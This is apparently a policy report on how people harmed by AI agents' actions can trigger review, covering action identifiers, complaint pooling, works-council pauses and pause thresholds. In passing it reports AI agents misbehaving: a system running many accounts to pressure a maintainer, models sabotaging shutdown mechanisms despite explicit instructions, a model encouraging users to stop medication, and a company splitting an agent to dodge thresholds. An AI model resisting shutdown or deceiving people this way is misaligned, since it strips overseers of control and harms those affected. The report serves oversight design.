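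A maintainer in this position sees a proposed change and several people who seem to want it. The maintainer can read the code, reject it, block the accounts or report them to the hosting platform. But the maintainer can't see that one AI system is behind all the accounts or that the institute, a government body, is running it, and so wouldn't think of complaining to the institute. Appealing to the accounts probably wouldn't have helped. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

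In both cases, the affected party's main protection was its power to refuse or remove something on its own system. The pottery has no such power over the kitchenware company's invoices. A right to contest decisions would not have helped either outsider, because nobody had made a decision about them.

### Agents inside AI companies

OpenAI was testing its agents internally, so no customers could have noticed a problem. The public learned of the test only after it had gone wrong. When an AI company uses agents for its own research, its staff may be the only people who can object in time.

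Days after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies jointly called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as *The Law of Stop* recounts. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Signing a statement that company leaders have also signed is fairly safe, so the number of signatories doesn't show that an engineer could safely object alone to an agent the team relies on. The statement was also about the speed of AI development and doesn't oblige any company to review a particular agent.

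Someone who objects alone has less protection. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers on safety staff, so it may not cover an engineer who only works alongside the agent. Staff may also have become more cautious since October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. The three dispute that account, according to the Associated Press.

Employees, unlike Hugging Face, have access to the operator's information about the agent. They may be able to see what someone told it to do, which permissions it had and whether anyone had turned its safeguards down. An outsider can't get that information by monitoring their own systems better.

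### Better records than people leave

Agents may well make reviews easier. If someone asks a clerk in October why they refused a refund in March, the clerk will probably have to guess. An agent's log can include the customer's request, the documents the agent read, every tool it used and the time of each step.

Hugging Face used AI to analyze its 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI's first account of the incident, which described a single system straying from its task, was also corrected using records. Five weeks after that account, investigators from two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, which is more material than most investigations of human misconduct have.

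At the kitchenware company, a single search of the log could find every cracked dish that the agent had blamed on both a packer and a supplier. If the pottery complained, the company could then clear Marta's record, along with those of packers who never complained. This system review would take almost no work, whereas with human clerks, someone would have to compare hundreds of handwritten or half-remembered reasons.

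The advantage depends on who can read the log. Hugging Face had a log because the agents were working on its machines, while the pottery has only an email. But giving the pottery the full log would be wrong, because it contains customers' photos and Marta's name. Shi and DiFranzo propose different views of the same record. A developer would see every step, and an affected person would see the action that involved them, the reason for it, the organization responsible and how to get the action corrected.

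A log made for fixing software may lack what a reviewer needs. For example, it may show that the agent changed an invoice but not which instruction allowed the change. To recreate the agent that acted, a reviewer needs to know which model, instructions and permissions were in use at the time. The company should also keep the log where the agent can't delete it. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs covers only high-risk systems, so the company may choose a much shorter period for an ordinary refund agent.

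An explanation the agent writes afterwards is much weaker evidence than the log. The model that misjudged the photos would be explaining its own mistake, and it might give a convincing reason unrelated to what happened.

Detailed logs also expose staff to monitoring. A record of everything the agent did will show which clerk approved a refund, how long that took and what the clerk typed. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's consent for a log that allows this kind of monitoring. The council could make its consent conditional on access to the log whenever a worker disputes something the agent recorded.

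## Designing review triggers for agents

A works council with access to the refund agent's log could find every dish that the agent blamed on both a packer and a supplier. But the council represents employees, so the pottery that lost €840 can't ask it to check the log. The other routes also have gaps when the system is an agent. The table compares the routes by how fast they work, whether outsiders can use them, whether anyone sees many cases together, whether they can stop the agent, and what it costs to cover one more agent.

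| Route | Speed | Reach to outsiders | View of patterns | Power to stop | Cost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works council | Months to negotiate; days if an agreement allows a pause | None | Good within one company | Strong in Germany, temporary in France | High if each agent needs its own agreement |
| Impact assessment | Months or years | Weak | Good in theory | None of its own | High, because agents change often |
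| Contesting a decision | Two weeks to three months | Only people with a decision to contest | Poor | Rare | Low until complaints arrive |
| Complaint to a regulator | Months or years | Good on paper | Good if the authority looks | Strong but seldom used | High, and the public pays |
| Incident report | Days | Depends on the law | Best | None in most places | Low |

The works council's power to stop a system rests on court cases. The French cases concerned tools that helped staff write or transcribe, so applying them to agents is an inference. In Germany, the council could use its veto over monitoring to make the company change the agent's log and still have no say in how the agent treats suppliers.

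We base our judgment about the speed of impact assessments on Canada's directive, which lets each department set its own schedule. We infer the staff time they require from the hypothetical refund agent, which changed about 18 times in three months. If each reassessment took an employee three days, reassessing the agent after every change would take 54 working days a quarter, which is nearly a full-time job.

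The deadlines for contesting a decision come from the Platform Work Directive and the GDPR. The claim that appeals reveal patterns poorly is also well supported, because an overturn rate depends heavily on who appeals. The claim that agents often leave people with no decision to contest is an inference from cases like the pottery's, and nobody seems to have counted how often this happens.

Regulators score low on speed because Article 85 of the AI Act sets no deadline and a US agency took 17 months to dismiss Derek Mobley's complaint. Their reach is good in theory, but New York received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Complaints about agents might be more common because people notice a missing payment more easily than a missing bias audit, but this is a guess.

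Incident reports get the best mark for patterns because drug regulators have used very incomplete reports to get drugs withdrawn. With AI, complaints led to a fast rollback even without a reporting system. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users complained online that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. About a week later, OpenAI restored the earlier version. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, suggest that likes and reposts served as a rough count of how many people had experienced the same problem. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that they linked to long conversations with ChatGPT. Their accounts read as separate personal stories and brought no comparable response. Complaints about an agent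 that underpays a dozen potteries are also unlikely to spread widely.

The pottery can't use the works council, and the routes it can use are slow or can't stop the agent. A better design would send the pottery's complaint to someone who can pause the agent within days.

### A design built from existing proposals

The pottery first needs a number to quote, and Shi and DiFranzo's identifier would put one on the email about the cracked dishes. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes also numbering each running copy of an agent and linking it to a legally responsible person or company, as a license plate links a car to its owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends numbering individual copies, because otherwise nobody could tell from the log which of several identical agents had acted. The company could then use the number on the email to look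 up the copy and its model, instructions and permissions.

Every outward action should have a number. Outward actions include payments, messages and changes to a record about someone, even if the record never leaves the company.

The email should also give an address for complaints. Shi and DiFranzo want public contact points to lead to the record of the action in question, not to a general feedback queue. One reason to go further than they do and use a single address for all companies is that most of the auditors' test calls in New York never reached the right department. An outside body could run the address, forward each complaint to the company the same day and keep a copy so that complaints can be counted.

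*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says a reporting system must specify which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. For agents, the rules could let anyone affected dispute any outward action by giving the action's number and saying what is wrong and what they want done. The rules could also require the company to pass on complaints it receives directly. All companies would have to use the same form so that their reports could be added up. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) finds that agents have no reporting standard yet, even for security incidents.

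The outside body would then pool the reports. Dai and colleagues propose collecting individual reports about one system until they meet a preset condition that triggers action, such as an investigation or a rollback. They contrast two American systems. The consumer finance regulator forwards complaints to banks, which must answer each one. Academics have found worrying patterns in those complaints, but the researchers know of no enforcement or legislation that came from such patterns. The vaccine reporting system screens for side effects that turn up unusually often, and has found several that way.

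A company that counts complaints about its own agent has the most information and can change the agent at once, but it may ignore what it finds. An outside body is more independent and can apply legal or media pressure, but it knows little beyond the complaints it receives. The two could share the work, with the company reporting each week how many payments, messages and deductions each agent made, and the outside body counting the complaints.

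The outside body should count reports separately for each configuration, meaning one combination of model, instructions and permissions. But if the company edits the instructions every week, no configuration lasts long enough to collect many reports. The outside body therefore also needs to count reports for each kind of action, such as deductions from suppliers, and continue that count when the configuration changes.

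Some changes should trigger a reassessment even if nobody has complained. Mushkani proposes that cities renew a system's authorization after a material change to its data, model, interface or purpose. For the refund agent, a new model or a new permission would qualify, but a friendlier greeting wouldn't. Permission to deduct money from invoices would have required a reassessment on the day someone granted it. To limit the work, the company could replay the cases that people had successfully disputed and reassess only the actions that the change affects.

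Staff representatives should be able to pause a kind of action while someone investigates. Mushkani proposes that cities have standing groups of 12 to 18 paid residents, chosen to reflect the population, who could recommend a pause. *The Law of Stop* describes a rule for Californian oil refineries, written after a 2012 fire at a Chevron plant. Under the rule, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Letting a works council order a pause combines these ideas with a clause that might appear in an agreement on scheduling software. The council should also have to consider requests from outsiders, because otherwise the change wouldn't help the pottery.

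Telling an agent to stop is an unreliable way to pause it. *The Law of Stop* cites tests from 2025 in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. It also describes an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files on the orders of a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. The company should instead pause deductions by withdrawing the agent's permission in the payment system, using a control that the agent can't alter and that only authorized people can operate.

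If the company rejects the pottery's complaint or misses a deadline, the pottery could appeal to the outside body. Mushkani proposes an independent office for city AI that hears appeals, monitors complaints and can commission audits. The company should also be able to appeal a pause it thinks is unjustified.

*The Law of Stop* adds a further safeguard by delaying certain actions before they become irreversible. If the company held every deduction for three working days after sending the email, the pottery could dispute the €840 before losing it. This would do more to make review timely than speeding up reviews of deductions already made. The delay should apply only where it does little harm, since delaying a refund, for example, would leave a customer waiting longer for their money.

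Nobody has tested these parts together. No city has yet taken Mushkani's framework through a full cycle of purchase, complaints and updates, and Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting mechanism like theirs in mainstream use for AI. The case for the design therefore rests on arithmetic and on what has worked separately in medicine, aviation and workplaces.

### From six reports to 81

Suppose agents take 1,000 harmful actions in a month and people notice 30% of them. Of the people who notice, 20% can find out whom to tell, and 10% of those send a report. With identifiers, 90% can find out whom to tell, and with an easy form, 30% of those send a report.

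| | Notice the harm | Can find whom to tell | Report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 300 | 60 | 6 |
| Easy form only | 300 | 60 | 18 |
| Identifiers only | 300 | 270 | 27 |
| Both | 300 | 270 | 81 |

These percentages are invented, but real ones would combine in the same way. A better form can't help people who don't know where to send it, and an identifier is of little use to someone who gives up partway through a long form. A company that fixes only one of these problems will be disappointed with the results and may conclude that few people have anything to complain about.

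Suppose one configuration caused all 1,000 harmful actions. Six reports a month is one or two a week, which could easily get lost among mistaken complaints. Eighty-one a month is about 19 a week, which anyone counting would notice.

Even then, 919 harmful actions go unreported. Most adverse drug reactions go unreported too. Nobody noticed 700 of the 1,000 harmful actions, so identifiers and forms can't help people report them. Marta, for example, wouldn't see the packing error unless the company told her. The company could raise the share of harmful actions that people notice above 30% by notifying them whenever an agent changes a record about them. It could look for the rest by checking a random sample of actions.

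### How many reports should pause an agent

Suppose a company runs 50 configurations, and each draws an average of two mistaken reports a week from people who misread an email or blame the agent for something a clerk did. If these reports arrive independently, the number each configuration receives in a week follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k reports is e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!, where m is the weekly average.

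A configuration with no fault has a 1.7% chance of receiving six or more reports in a week, so a threshold of six would cause about 0.8 false pauses a week across 50 configurations. With a threshold of eight, the chance falls to 0.11%, or about one false pause every 18 weeks across all 50. Suppose a fault raises one configuration's average to ten reports a week.

| Pause at | False pauses | Fault caught within one week | Fault caught within two weeks |
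|---|---|---|---|
| 6 reports in a week | About 43 a year | 93% | Over 99% |
| 8 reports in a week | About 3 a year | 78% | 95% |

The better threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a false pause costs €500 in clerks' time and a fault costs suppliers €4,000 for every week it continues. Pausing at six would cost about €20,000 a year more in false pauses. It would catch each fault about a fifth of a week sooner on average, saving suppliers about €840. The lower threshold would therefore pay off only if there were about 24 or more faults a year. If a fault cost €40,000 a week, two or three a year would be enough.

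The company could also use both thresholds. At six reports, someone reads them that day. At eight, the payment system withdraws the agent's permission to make deductions until someone has found the cause or ruled out a fault. Reading six complaints takes perhaps half an hour, so 43 unnecessary readings would take only about 22 hours a year.

A fixed threshold would pause busy agents too often. An agent with four times the workload might draw eight mistaken reports a week, and a threshold of eight would then pause it in more than half of all weeks. It would need a threshold of 18 or 19 to have a rate of false pauses similar to the less busy agent's. The outside body therefore needs the company's weekly totals. The threshold would also have to rise after the company introduced an easier form, which would bring in more mistaken reports as well as more genuine ones.

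Another weakness of a weekly count is that every week brings a new chance of a false alarm. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the counting goes on. The tests also look for harm to particular groups. Suppose small suppliers make up 20% of all suppliers but send 35% of the complaints, or 1.75 times their share. If they send at most 25% more reports per harmful action than the average supplier does, the agent must be harming them at least 1.4 times as often as average (1.75 ÷ 1.25). The 25% is an assumption that nobody can check from the reports alone. In data on mortgages and vaccines, the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that had first revealed the problem.

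### Complaints written by machines

Anyone with a chatbot could produce 500 convincing complaints overnight. Complaints written with AI should still be allowed, because the owner of the pottery may write better with help, and people who struggle with the language of the form may need it most. The outside body should count the number of disputed actions rather than the number of letters.

Identifiers make it fairly easy to stop one party from inflating the count. A complaint counts only if it quotes the number of a real action, each number counts once, and each affected party can add only one complaint a week. The pottery received one email about one deduction, so even 500 letters from it would add only one complaint. To add eight in one week, an attacker would need eight real transactions in eight names.

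A determined attacker could still open eight customer accounts. Chan and colleagues discuss this problem for agents, and cite someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by creating fake accounts to stream machine-made songs. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity behind an agent and reveal it only when necessary. The outside body could do the same for complainants, confirming to the company that eight different people had complained without naming them.

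Chan and colleagues acknowledge that checking identities can discourage whistleblowers and expose people if someone steals the data. Marta may not want to say that her employer's agent is wrong if she has to prove who she is. Someone could still read anonymous reports, but they wouldn't count toward an automatic pause.

### Tactical stops

A rival pottery might want the agent to stop deducting money from its own invoices, and a union in a pay dispute might want to stop everything. Suppose six people agree to complain in the same week. If mistaken reports average two a week, the total would reach the threshold of eight about 59% of the time, so the threshold offers little protection against a small group that plans ahead.

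The protection has to come from what happens after a review is triggered. A rival gains very little from a pause that affects only deductions and ends after a few days unless a reader finds something wrong. Clerks can approve deductions by hand during the pause, so the company still gets the money it is owed. Staff representatives should have to give a reason for ordering a pause, and their pauses should get the same early check. Mushkani also recommends safeguards such as term limits, rotation and conflict-of-interest rules to keep organized interests from taking over an oversight group.

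Legislators could also punish false complaints. *The Law of Stop* notes that London's railway rules already make it an offence to set off an emergency system without reasonable cause. But measures against misuse can deter people with good reason to act. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. A pause on deductions is easy to reverse, so a fine makes sense only for people who knowingly lie.

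### Reviewers who rely on AI

A company that receives 81 reports a month will probably have an AI system read them first. If that system uses the model that misjudged the photos of the dishes, it may misjudge them again and reject the pottery's complaint. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a checker can miss the same problems as an agent when it uses the same model, context and evidence. A different model may not help if it has only the same incomplete record, and a human who reads the agent's summary has a similar problem.

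The reviewer therefore needs evidence that the agent didn't use. The pottery may have photographed the dishes before shipping them, and the courier may have recorded a dropped crate. Shi and DiFranzo ask organizations to state who checks an action, what evidence the checker gets, how that evidence differs from the agent's, and what happens if the check fails. A company that had to answer these questions about its refund agent might notice that its checker had seen only the agent's photos.

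The outside body should also count complaints before any human or machine has judged them. If an AI reviewer could dismiss complaints before they were counted, a single mistaken belief about cracked dishes would both cause the harm and keep complaints about it out of the count. Automated review is still useful for grouping similar complaints and finding the relevant part of the log, because a person can easily check that work.

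### Splitting an agent to stay under the threshold

Suppose the company divides the faulty configuration into five, each with a fifth of the work. Each would then draw about two of the ten weekly reports, as many as a configuration without a fault used to draw. Before the split, the faulty configuration had a 78% chance of reaching eight reports in a week. After it, the chance that at least one of the five does so is about 0.55%.

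The company may not have meant to hide anything. Developers often divide a task among several agents because this works better, and an agent can create helpers. Chan and colleagues propose using an identifier to link these helpers to the agent that created them. The outside body could then add up the five counts, and the chance of catching the fault would return to 78%.

Linked identifiers won't catch a company that sets up five apparently unrelated agents. That is a reason to keep the second count, which groups complaints by company and kind of action. The outside body would add up all the complaints about this company's deductions, whichever agent made the deductions. The company could still divide its business among several subsidiaries, but that is far more trouble than copying a configuration. Identifiers also need protection against forgery, or a dishonest company could attach someone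 else's identifier to its own agent's emails.

### Named tools or kinds of action

The company's agreement with its works council could name the refund agent, or it could cover anything that deducts money from a supplier. Brenscheidt recommends the second approach to employers. It also suits workers and suppliers, because if the agreement names one agent, the company can reset the complaint count by replacing that agent.

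Shi and DiFranzo argue that one rule for a whole agent will be too strict for some actions and too lax for others, because the same agent takes both trivial and serious actions. They suggest distinguishing the kinds of action in the first column below. The rules in the last column are only illustrations.

| Kind of action | What the refund agent does | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Looks up an order | Keep a log |
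| Reversible change inside the company | Records Marta's packing error | Tell Marta, and give her a number to quote |
| Message to an outsider | Texts the neighbor about the pan | Include a number and the address for complaints |
| Payment or deduction | Takes €840 off an invoice | Hold deductions for three days; pause them at eight reports a week |
| Acting in someone's name | Signs as the purchasing clerk | Get the clerk's agreement first |
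| Change that is hard to reverse | Deletes 212 messages | Ask a person first, and keep a backup for six months |

These rules would still apply if the company changed the model, bought a new agent or gave an old one more permissions. They would also make each additional agent easier to cover, because the company and the council would negotiate about deductions once, not for every product that can make them. German law offers some evidence that such wording lasts. The works councils' veto over monitoring systems, which dates from 1972 and doesn't specify a technology, now covers reliability scores and agents' logs.

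The advantage of naming a tool is that nobody can argue about whether the rule applies to it. If the agreement lists kinds of action instead, the company might call the €840 a "quality adjustment" rather than a deduction. The agreement can prevent this by defining the action by its effect, for example as anything that leaves a supplier with less money than it invoiced. That definition would also cover a clerk who corrects a typing error, so the agreement would need to limit it to actions that software takes without a person's approval.

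The agreement can also list the tools in use and the kinds of action each may take. A worker or supplier could use the list to see which software to ask about, and the company would have to update it whenever it gave an agent a new permission. If someone forgot to update it, the rule on deductions would still apply to an agent that made deductions.
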